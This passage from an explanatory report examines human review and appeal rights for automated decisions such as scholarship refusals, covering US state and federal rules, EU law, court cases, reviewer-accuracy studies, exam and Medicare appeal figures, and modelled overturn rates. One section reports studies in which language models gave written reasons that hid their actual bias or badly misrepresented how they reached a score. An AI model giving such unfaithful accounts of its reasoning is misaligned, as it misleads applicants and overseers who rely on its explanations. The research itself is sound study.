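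The Chamber is right that an informal promise is a poor basis for planning. But the definition of meaningful human review has been law since May, and a scholarship office could have started choosing and training reviewers then. The 60-day cure period and the court order also make an immediate penalty unlikely. A short delay would do little harm if deployers used it to set up a working review process, though every month would leave some refused applicants without a review.

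EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wanted stronger rules, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the October hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made more concrete proposals. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewer considered, because people can challenge a decision only if they can identify its grounds.

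### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules let a business either allow people to opt out of automated decision-making and use another process, or let them appeal the decision to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn it.

An opt-out is useful to someone who already has a reason to distrust the software, as a student with an unusual school record might. The student with the savings transfers has no reason to expect trouble when she uploads her statement, so she would probably let the software read it and learn of the mistake too late to opt out. An appeal would suit her much better, but the business, not the applicant, chooses between the two.

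The rules require neither safeguard when a business uses the technology solely to assess a person's ability to perform when deciding whether to admit, accept or hire them, as long as the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A for-profit college could use this exception for software that predicts how well applicants will do on a course. The exception would be much harder to apply to a scholarship based on income, because a family's earnings do not show how well a student will perform.

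In some respects, a Californian applicant covered by the state's rules has a firmer right. Zweifel-Keegan mentions no limit like Colorado's commercial reasonableness. But Colorado's weaker right covers many more refusals, because the Californian rules apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision and reach few of the organisations that award scholarships.

### Appeals against federal agencies

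State laws like these do not govern how US federal agencies award or cancel grants. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025, gives the agencies their own instructions on AI. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. These can include decisions that affect a person's access to education or to important government services.

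The memorandum says agencies that use high-impact AI must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies can use an existing appeal process, and whatever process they use should not burden people unnecessarily. The memorandum does not define human review in nearly as much detail as Colorado does, and "when appropriate" leaves agencies considerable discretion.

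The National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled its grants in the same month, after DOGE had entered their descriptions into ChatGPT. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce its safeguards, so it came too late for those grant holders. It might not have covered them anyway, because the government could have disputed that the chatbot's answers were a principal basis for the cancellations. A grant holder in the same position today could cite the memorandum in an appeal to the agency, but could not ordinarily sue the agency for ignoring it, because it is an instruction from one part of the government to another.

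## What an applicant must be told in order to appeal

A right to human review does little for an applicant who cannot tell what to dispute. The people who lost their humanities grants nominally had a right to appeal, but their notices gave them no figure or criterion to challenge. A reason is good enough if the applicant can use it to find a mistake and work out what evidence would correct it. "We recorded a family income of $78,000, and the limit is $60,000" meets this standard, even though it doesn't explain how the software got the figure. The program's source code would not meet it, because hardly any applicant could find the mistake there.

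Explaining a decision well also prevents pointless appeals. A family that really earns $78,000 can see from the same sentence that a review would not change the decision, which saves the programme $150.

### Four kinds of information

A deployer can tell an applicant that it used software, what data the software used, what the principal reasons for the result were, and how a different input would have changed it. The table shows what the student with the misread bank statement, whose family earns $52,000, would learn from each disclosure.

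| Information | What the programme might write | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Use of software | "We used an automated system to assess your application." | She may be able to ask for a review, but not what to dispute |
| Data used, by category | "The system considered your bank statement." | Where a mistake could be, but not whether there is one |
| Data used, by value | "The system recorded an income of $78,000." | The figure is wrong |
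| Principal reason | "Your income is above the limit of $60,000." | Something is wrong, because her family earns less |
| Effect of a different input | "With a recorded income below $60,000, you would have been eligible." | Correcting the income would reverse the refusal |

The notice gives the recorded figure, and the applicant can see that it is too high by exactly the amount her parents moved out of their savings, so she knows which account statement to send. If the notice gave only the limit, she might think the programme counts her grandmother's pension.

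Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, gives a similar example from hiring. An applicant who reads that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. For example, a foundation might explain in detail why an essay scored 55 and never mention that it rejects everyone below 60.

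### How a different input would have changed the result

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that deployers explain automated decisions with counterfactuals, statements of what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. The deployer can look for one by changing an input, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

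Suppose another scholarship combines merit and need in one score and makes an award at 70 points or more:

score = 20 × grade average + essay mark − income in thousands of dollars

The student has a grade average of 3.5 and an essay mark of 62, and the software has recorded her family's income as $78,000. Her score is

20 × 3.5 + 62 − 78 = 54

She is 16 points short. She would have won with a recorded income of $62,000, or with an essay mark of 78. Better grades alone would not have been enough, because she would have needed an average of 4.3 on a scale that ends at 4. With her family's true income of $52,000, she would have scored 80 and won comfortably.

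The counterfactuals about income and the essay are both true, but only the one about income would help the student find the mistake. Software that generates counterfactuals often looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result, so which one she receives depends on how the software compares $16,000 of income with 16 essay marks. If it treats the essay change as smaller, she will read that she needed a better essay and may spend the next year practising her writing. Advice on how to succeed next time is not the same as grounds for an appeal. For an appeal, the programme should list the value it recorded for every input and, for each, the change that would have been enough by itself to reverse the result.

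In a competitive selection, the 70-point cutoff depends on who else applied, so the programme can tell the applicant what score she needed this year but not what she will need next year.

### Scores that nobody could check in Houston

The Houston school district in Texas rated its teachers with software called EVAAS, which uses students' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. The district used the scores as grounds for dismissing teachers. SAS, which owned the software, treated its code and equations as trade secrets, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them either.

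Houston teachers could lose their jobs because of a mistake in the data or the code, and they had no way of finding it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith refused to throw out their claim that this violated due process. He applied an older rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. That rule is almost identical to the standard of usefulness proposed here.

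Finding an error might not have been enough to get it corrected. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to reanalyze the entire district, which might change everyone else's scores too. Any scholarship that scores applicants relative to one another could have the same problem.

Smith reasoned that if a public agency bases dismissals on a secret formula that teachers cannot check, the remedy is to end the policy. He did not think SAS had to publish the formula. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

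The decision is a limited precedent for applicants. It came from a single trial court, and the teachers already held jobs that the constitution protected as property. A first-time scholarship applicant usually cannot claim that protection.

### What the Court of Justice requires

European data protection law entitles anyone subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the agency had reached her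 score.

A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores produced by the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate. She had reason to check, because the score the agency had sent her described her as very creditworthy.

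The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a standard closer to what an ordinary person can use. The agency must tell CK which personal data it used and how, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data protection law. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment. The Court suggested that it could be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

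The agency had also argued that trade secrets excused it from telling her more. Austrian law supported this, since it generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not disclose the algorithm. If it believes that even the explanation would reveal a secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

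This arrangement is sensible for the weights in an essay-scoring model. It should rarely matter for the student's income, because the $78,000 figure is information about her family, and a company would struggle to claim it as its own secret.

The judgment has three weaknesses for applicants. It concerns a right of access, so an applicant has to ask for the information. The right covers only decisions that are solely automated, and it can take years to enforce. CK had won in Austria more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled, but a student who has to pay her fees this autumn needs the figure in her refusal letter.

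### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap because it applies even when a person made the final decision. Someone affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

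An explanation of the system's role tells the student whether an official read her bank statement or only the software's figure. The main elements should include the income limit and the $78,000. But the Act does not define "main elements", and a university could try to satisfy the requirement with the words "your family's income". A court that followed the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would probably ask for more, because an explanation she cannot use is hardly meaningful. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the answer, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will usually not help a researcher whose grant proposal a model screened out, because research grants mostly fall outside Annex III.

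It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is not in the chapter on high-risk systems that lawmakers postponed in 2026, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer can therefore argue that it has no high-risk decisions to explain until then, and an applicant cannot count on defeating that argument. Even after that date, a private university whose software falls under the exemption for older systems may not owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

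### Colorado's model scholarship notice

Colorado's Act requires deployers to send an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, even if nobody requests one. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of the state's rules required the explanation to give specific principal reasons. A deployer could not cite only its "internal standards or policies". If a score was a principal reason, the explanation had to include the score and identify the data behind it. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, the explanation had to name that fact. If information was missing, it had to list what the applicant should supply.

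The draft then illustrated these requirements with a scholarship decision. An incoming student applies for an award of up to full tuition with room and board, and the software grants her half of the tuition and nothing for room and board. The sample notice states that the school used an automated system, that a human reviewer "verified the outcome", and that she is eligible only for a 50% tuition scholarship, worth $16,850 in her first year. It lists her income, the financial information in her bank statements and her high school grades as the principal reasons.

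She could ask for a review after reading this notice, but she would struggle to say what was wrong. She cannot tell whether her income or her grades halved the award, or what income the school recorded, so she would not know if the software had counted transfers from savings as income. The notice does not mention room and board, which may be worth as much to her as the missing tuition. A reviewer who "verified the outcome" may have read the bank statements or only glanced at the software's recommendation.

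In a better example from the same draft, an organisation refuses someone help with the costs of buying a home and says in its notice that the applicant's income is above the programme's limit of $75,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 would know at once that something had gone wrong, but the notice still leaves out the income that the organisation recorded.

In the draft's defence, the department presented the scholarship notice as only part of a longer one, and the student could request her personal data separately, but she would have no reason to do so unless she suspected a mistake. Zweifel-Keegan describes a similar arrangement in California, where people can ask what specific output the software produced about them and how the business used it.

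It is unclear whether the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November still include the model notice, because the department revised the draft twice before then. Thornhill was still asking for reasons specific to each decision in late October, in response to the first revision, so that revision probably had not fixed the weakness.

A more useful notice would not have to be much longer. Suppose the school gives full tuition with room and board to students with a family income below $60,000 and a grade average of at least 3.5, and half tuition to those who earn somewhat more. It could write:

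> We have awarded you half tuition, which is $16,850 for your first year, but not full tuition or room and board. The reason is your family's income. Our software read your bank statement and recorded an income of $78,000, and the limit for the full award is $60,000. We recorded your grade average as 3.7, which is high enough, so with an income below $60,000 you would have received full tuition with room and board. A member of our staff compared these figures with the limits but did not open your bank statement. The attached list shows every deposit that we counted as income. If we counted money that your family moved between its own accounts, you can send us a statement from the other account. You can use the link below to correct your data or to ask a person to reconsider the decision.

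The school already has all of this information, so a program could fill in the letter automatically. The account may belong to the student's parents, in which case the school might have to send the list of deposits to them instead. Schools would be most tempted to leave out the sentence about the staff member, but the embarrassment of sending it to thousands of students might persuade some of them to open the statements.

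### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

The improved letter is easy to write because the software applied two fixed limits. A language model that gives an essay 55 out of 100 can also generate an explanation, such as that the applicant "lacks concrete goals", but that explanation is not a record of how the model arrived at the score. Even if the essay does lack concrete goals, the low score may have come from something else, such as the essay's length or dialect.

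In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models choose job applicants to interview, and changed details that indicated race and gender while keeping the qualifications the same. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so a rejected candidate who read it would have looked for the problem in their own qualifications.

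Models have also been unreliable at producing counterfactuals about themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. The models usually succeeded, but they altered far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they tended to make one too small to change the prediction. A scholarship programme that relied on such an answer might tell an applicant that one more example of volunteering would have won her the award when it would have made no difference.

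More recent results are better, but not good enough to justify trusting any individual explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Across 18 newer models, the explanations helped, and a model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for it. But between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were badly misleading. At that rate, a programme that refuses 4,000 people would send 200 to 600 misleading letters.

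People also give reasons that were not their real ones, often without realising it, so an official's explanation is not automatically better. Software has the advantage that the deployer can rerun it. If the stated reason is a lack of concrete goals, the programme can add a paragraph of concrete goals to the essay and rescore it several times, since the model may score the same text slightly differently each time. If the average score rises from 55 to 68, the reason was probably real, but if it rises only to 56, the programme should leave that reason out of the letter.

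Colorado's August draft would also have given deployers a legal reason to run this kind of test. Under the draft, a deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome would have broken the law, so copying an untested paragraph from a model into a notice would have been risky. If an applicant disproves the reason she was given, for example by showing that her essay contains three concrete goals, the deployer should reconsider the score and not defend it with a new reason she never had a chance to answer.

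### Whether detailed reasons help people cheat

Many deployers object that applicants who learn how a system works will exploit it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw argued that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model, and asked Colorado to require disclosure of only the categories of data behind a score. A notice limited to those categories would have the same problem as the model scholarship notice.

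The Chamber is right that reverse-engineering can be easy. The scholarship formula above has three inputs, so it has three weights and at most one constant. Four applicants with sufficiently different figures could compare their scores and work out all of these with school algebra. A large language model would be much harder to reconstruct in this way.

But knowing the formula does not lower anyone's income. An applicant could forge a bank statement, but she could do that just as well knowing only that poorer families have a better chance. Checking the documents protects against forgery. Most programmes publish their income limits anyway, because they want eligible people to apply.

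The objection is stronger for essays. If applicants discover that a model scores long essays higher, they will write long ones, and the score will become less informative. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because families who can pay an admissions consultant will find out before everyone else. The programme can still give each applicant useful reasons for her essay's score without publishing the weights, and an auditor or regulator can examine the weights in private.

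Secrecy is easiest to justify in fraud checks. If the Dutch student grant agency had told students how many risk points it gave for living close to their parents, some of those who were cheating would have registered at an address further away. That is a reason to withhold the criteria before an inspection, but a much weaker reason to withhold a student's own score after the agency has fined her, when she needs it to ask why she was inspected.

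## How often human review corrects a wrong decision

A clear refusal letter can help the student with the misread bank statement to appeal, but the reviewer still has to recognise the mistake. In most experiments on human review, people check a machine's output without hearing from the person it concerns. Exam boards and health insurers report the results of hundreds of thousands of real appeals, but their figures leave out wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

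### Early doubts about human checkers

The older research gave little reason for confidence in human review. In 2021, Green examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. He found that people were generally unable to provide this oversight, and that promising it made flawed systems look legitimate.

Other researchers worried about selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits one's prejudices. In Dutch experiments, they gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not trust an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the experiment was repeated with 1,345 civil servants. The repeat took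 place shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came mainly in decision tasks. Combinations did better where people outperformed the AI. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that people now have the advantage in fewer tasks.

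These results matter more for second opinions on essays than for the student's appeal, which brings new evidence.

### Overseers and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

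Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third of them worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both kinds of model equally often. They had favoured women when working alone. That preference disappeared when they used the fair models, but with the generic models they favoured men, despite the warning.

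The professionals often went against the models' advice, though. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer who often disagrees with the software can evidently still pass on its bias, so a high number of overrides does not prove that oversight is working.

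The experiment was artificial, with payments of around €5 and applicants described only by six characteristics. The professionals had no information that could show a particular grade was wrong. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

### Checking a figure against a document

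*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to the student's case. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports, each with a statement such as that emissions in 2020 were 533 "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

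Each participant checked ten tables. The analysis used the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about two thirds of these seven correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

Their success depended heavily on the type of mistake. They caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. When they had to understand the reporting rules to see the problem, they caught only 31%.

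The student's error belongs with the last group. Every deposit on the bank statement is real, and the total of $78,000 may be correct. A reviewer notices the problem only if she knows that transfers between a family's own accounts are not earnings. If the programme tells her only to check the software's arithmetic, she may get the same total and confirm the refusal.

A scholarship officer should do better than an online worker who had just read three screens of instructions. She would also know from the student's letter which deposits to check. Beck and colleagues did not test either advantage, so their 31% is a reason for caution about checks without an appeal, but it does not estimate how appeals would turn out.

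### Scores in admissions and marking

The best recent evidence from education suggests that a score does not easily sway experts who read the whole file. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment inside the admissions process of a selective American university, with 19,545 real applications from the 2022 cycle.

The researchers trained two models on slightly different years of past admissions, because deliberately giving some applicants bad scores would have been unethical. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, the admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If the officers relied on the scores, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often.

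Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The result is less reassuring than it first appears, because so few applicants got in. The estimate's uncertainty runs from roughly −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and at the upper end, a luckier score would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter. The officers also worked under favourable conditions, since they had the essays and recommendation letters and the university used no cut-off score. An official who approves a list of 4,000 refusals does not have the essays or letters in front of her.

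Lee and colleagues could not test whether the officers corrected mistakes, because no one can say which applicants a university ought to have admitted. Other studies they review had mixed results. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the score displayed was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another study, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one randomised trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but the tool made no measurable difference to overall outcomes.

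When people review an AI's marks, it is hard to tell whether they agree with a mark or are deferring to it. *PyEvalAI* (2025) describes a university course in which an AI graded 277 student solutions and human tutors then checked and corrected its work. The tutors kept the AI's mark for 182 solutions (66%). Those marks may have been right, but some tutors might have chosen a different mark if they had graded without seeing the AI's.

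### What makes reviewers better

Reviewers do better if they form their own view before they see the AI's decision. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after reading background information and seeing a number that could mislead them. On average, the estimates of those who saw the number last were 68% of the way from that number to the true value, compared with 51% for those who saw it first.

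Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. An expert who had said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically settle on about 50%. That may be sensible if the AI is as good as the expert, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. Averaging would make no sense for the bank statement, because the family earned either $52,000 or $78,000, and a compromise of $65,000 would still get the student refused.

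The pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, which is normal for many reviewers. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

The work each answer requires also affects how many errors reviewers catch. Half of Beck's participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% against 66%. But when a reviewer misses a wrongful refusal, the student goes without her scholarship. A programme that requires a written justification for every reversal but only a click for every confirmation pushes reviewers towards that mistake.

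Paying for accuracy did not help in that experiment, although the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top 10%. Attitudes to AI made more difference, as sceptical people found more errors and were more accurate overall, despite rejecting more correct figures. A programme could tell reviewers how often the software has been wrong, though it can hardly hire them for their opinions about technology. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) makes a related recommendation to give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

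Software can also help to choose which cases people review. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested whether disagreement between several AI models identified the answers they had marked least accurately. It did for structured questions with one right answer, so sending the disputed answers to a human marker was cheap and effective. For essays and other holistic tasks, this method was little better than picking answers at random, perhaps because the models made the same mistakes.

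### Appeals against exam grades

School exams in England provide the largest set of appeals in education. People marked most of these exams, so the figures show how human review works in general, not how well it corrects AI. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers 6.5 million grades from summer 2025. Schools challenged 4.6% of all grades and exam boards changed 1.1% of all grades, so the overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes) was about 24%. Almost every changed grade went up.

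The system is also fast. An ordinary review of marking took an average of 6.3 days for GCSEs and 4.5 days for A-levels and the related AS qualifications, and the exam boards met their deadlines in 99.9% of cases. By comparison, Colorado's new rules allow 45 days for a review.

The overturn rate varies widely by subject. In GCSE engineering, schools challenged 9.3% of grades and the exam boards changed 0.8%, so fewer than one challenge in ten succeeded. In economics, schools challenged 8.9% and the boards changed 3.4%, so more than a third succeeded. This suggests that the number of appeals is a poor guide to how many decisions are wrong.

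The stakes also influence who appeals. A quarter of the challenged GCSE grades were 3s, just below the 4 that students need for many courses and jobs. A student whose 7 should have been an 8 has just as good a case but less reason to appeal.

Wales has similar exams to England but a much lower appeal rate. Qualifications Wales' *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that 1.4% of GCSE grades were challenged and 0.3% changed, compared with 4.3% and 1.0% in England. The share of challenged grades that were changed was similar, at roughly a fifth in Wales and a quarter in England. Welsh markers may be somewhat more accurate, but the simplest explanation for most of the gap in corrected grades is that Welsh schools ask for fewer reviews.

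The result also depends on what counts as an error. English exam boards are supposed to correct marking mistakes, not to replace one reasonable mark with another. Whittaker, in *52% rise in GCSE grade changes*, reports that the number of changed GCSE grades rose by 52% in 2017 and that the head of Ofqual told MPs some boards "didn't follow rules". Schools Week (2017) reported that the number of GCSE reviews rose by 44% in the same year, which could account for most of the increase. But if some boards did apply a more generous standard, students gained higher grades even though the original marking was no worse.

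Most marking is never reviewed. According to EdCentral's *How many marking errors were there in this year's exams?*, the boards reviewed 513,045 of more than 17.5 million exam papers and other components in summer 2025, and all the errors they found were in that 3%. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* describes research suggesting that many thousands of students could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. A review would not necessarily have helped these students, because a strict mark can still be reasonable.

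### Medicare Advantage, where most appeals succeed

The best large set of figures on refusals comes from American health insurance. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests wholly or partly. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those appealed, at least in part.

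Those percentages amount to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that weren't appealed may have been much sounder. The reversals therefore don't show that four fifths of all the refusals, or 3.3 million, were wrong. Even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

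As in *Mathews*, some reversals may reflect new evidence rather than a bad first decision. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

There are other reasons not to expect an 80% overturn rate from a scholarship programme. A patient usually has help from a doctor who knows the rules, has handled such refusals before and may not get paid if the refusal stands, while a scholarship applicant often appeals alone. Insurers can approve one more patient without refusing another, but a competition for ten fellowships has ten winners however many appeals succeed. The figures also do not separate refusals by AI from refusals by people.

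Even within American health insurance, the reversal rate varies widely, from 51% at the insurer Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, reviewers reversed only 28.7% of appealed refusals in 2022. The finding most likely to apply to scholarships, grants and credentials is that few people appeal. In both parts of Medicare, patients did not appeal around nine in ten refusals, even though their health was at stake.

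### What happens to 320 wrong refusals

Suppose that 320 of the scholarship programme's 4,000 refusals (8%) are wrong, and a quarter of the wrongly refused students appeal. That makes 80 appeals. Another 184 come from the 5% of the 3,680 rightly refused students who appeal because they misunderstood the rule or hoped for an exception, for a total of 264.

A perfect reviewer reverses the 80 wrong refusals and confirms the other 184. Her overturn rate is

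80 / 264 ≈ 30%

The overturn rate is nearly four times the true error rate of 8%, because wrongly refused students were five times as likely to appeal as correctly refused students. If both groups had been equally likely to appeal, a perfect reviewer's overturn rate would have matched the error rate.

Even with a reviewer who never makes a mistake, 240 students who qualified for $5,000 each still receive nothing and lose $1.2 million in total.

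A more realistic reviewer catches 80% of the wrong refusals that reach her and mistakenly reverses 5% of the sound ones. She restores 64 scholarships and gives about nine to students who do not qualify. This leaves 256 wrong refusals in the programme. Students never appealed 240 of them, 15 times as many as the 16 she missed. A perfect reviewer would have caught those 16. If half of the wrongly refused students appealed instead of a quarter, the realistic reviewer would restore another 64 scholarships without becoming any more accurate.

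### Who appeals

The 80 students who appeal are probably not a random sample of the 320. Huq expects wealthier families to appeal more often, but neither Ofqual's report on exam reviews nor KFF's analysis breaks appeals down by income or education, so neither shows whether he is right.

The English rules could produce a difference because exam boards accept requests only from schools and colleges, as they did in 2020. A school with experienced staff and time to check borderline results can presumably find more promising cases than a school without them. In summer 2025, 17% of GCSE students had at least one grade challenged.

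A gap of this kind could exist even when the overturn rate looks respectable. Suppose that half of the 320 wrongly refused students have parents who went to university, and that 40% of these students appeal, compared with 10% of the others. That gives 64 appeals from the first group and 16 from the second, which is still 80. A perfect reviewer corrects all of them, and the overall overturn rate is still 30%. Although the software wrongly refused the same number of students in each group, 96 in the first group and 144 in the second remain wrongly refused after review, because the second group appealed less often.

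The programme would not see this in its reviewers' decisions, because they treated every appeal correctly. It would have to compare the people who appealed with everyone it had refused.

### Reading an overturn rate

An overturn rate of 30% can come from a good or useless reviewer, and from fairly accurate or terrible software. The table compares the two reviewers above with three other versions of the programme.

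| Situation | Wrong refusals at first | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 320 | 264 | 80 | 30% | 240 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of sound refusals | 320 | 264 | 73, of which 9 mistaken | 28% | 256 |
| Reviewer reverses 30% of appeals at random | 320 | 264 | 79, of which 55 mistaken | 30% | 296 |
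| Perfect reviewer, and clearer letters: half of the wrongly refused appeal, and 2% of the rightly refused | 320 | 234 | 160 | 68% | 160 |
| Perfect reviewer, but much worse software, and 10% of both groups appeal | 1,200 | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1,080 |

The random reviewer has almost the same overturn rate as the perfect one, but she gives 55 scholarships to students who do not qualify. The programme with the worse software also has a 30% overturn rate, but it leaves more than four times as many students wrongly refused. A regulator who saw only the overturn rates could not tell these three programmes apart.

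Clearer letters more than double the overturn rate, to 68%, and 80 more students receive the money they were owed. The software is exactly as accurate as before, but a newspaper might report that the programme now gets two thirds of its challenged decisions wrong. A programme that feared this headline could lower its overturn rate by making its letters vague again.

The reversal rate still has some uses. If all 80 reversals were correct, at least 2% of the 4,000 refusals were wrong. A sudden change can reveal a fault, for example if the rate doubles in the week after a software update while the number and type of appeals stay the same. A rate close to zero over hundreds of appeals is a reason to check whether reviewers are reading the files, although it could also mean that the software is very accurate, or that the letters are so confusing that only people who were correctly refused appeal.

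To estimate the software's error rate, the programme has to look at refusals that nobody appealed. It could draw 200 of the 4,000 at random and check each against the original documents, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes a file. If 8% of the refusals were wrong, the checkers should find about 16 mistakes. Allowing for chance, that would suggest between 170 and 470 wrong refusals in all. This range is wide, but the programme could not calculate one from the overturn rate alone.

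The people who check such a sample can miss errors too. If they catch only 80%, they will find about 13 mistakes and estimate 256 wrong refusals instead of 320. If they wrongly count transfers from savings as earnings, they may miss every error of that kind and conclude that the software is nearly perfect.

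## How to design an appeal path that works

Of the 4,000 students whom the scholarship programme refuses, 264 appeal, and 80 of them have a good case. European data protection law or a statute like Colorado's may set minimum conditions for their reviews, but the programme decides most of the design.

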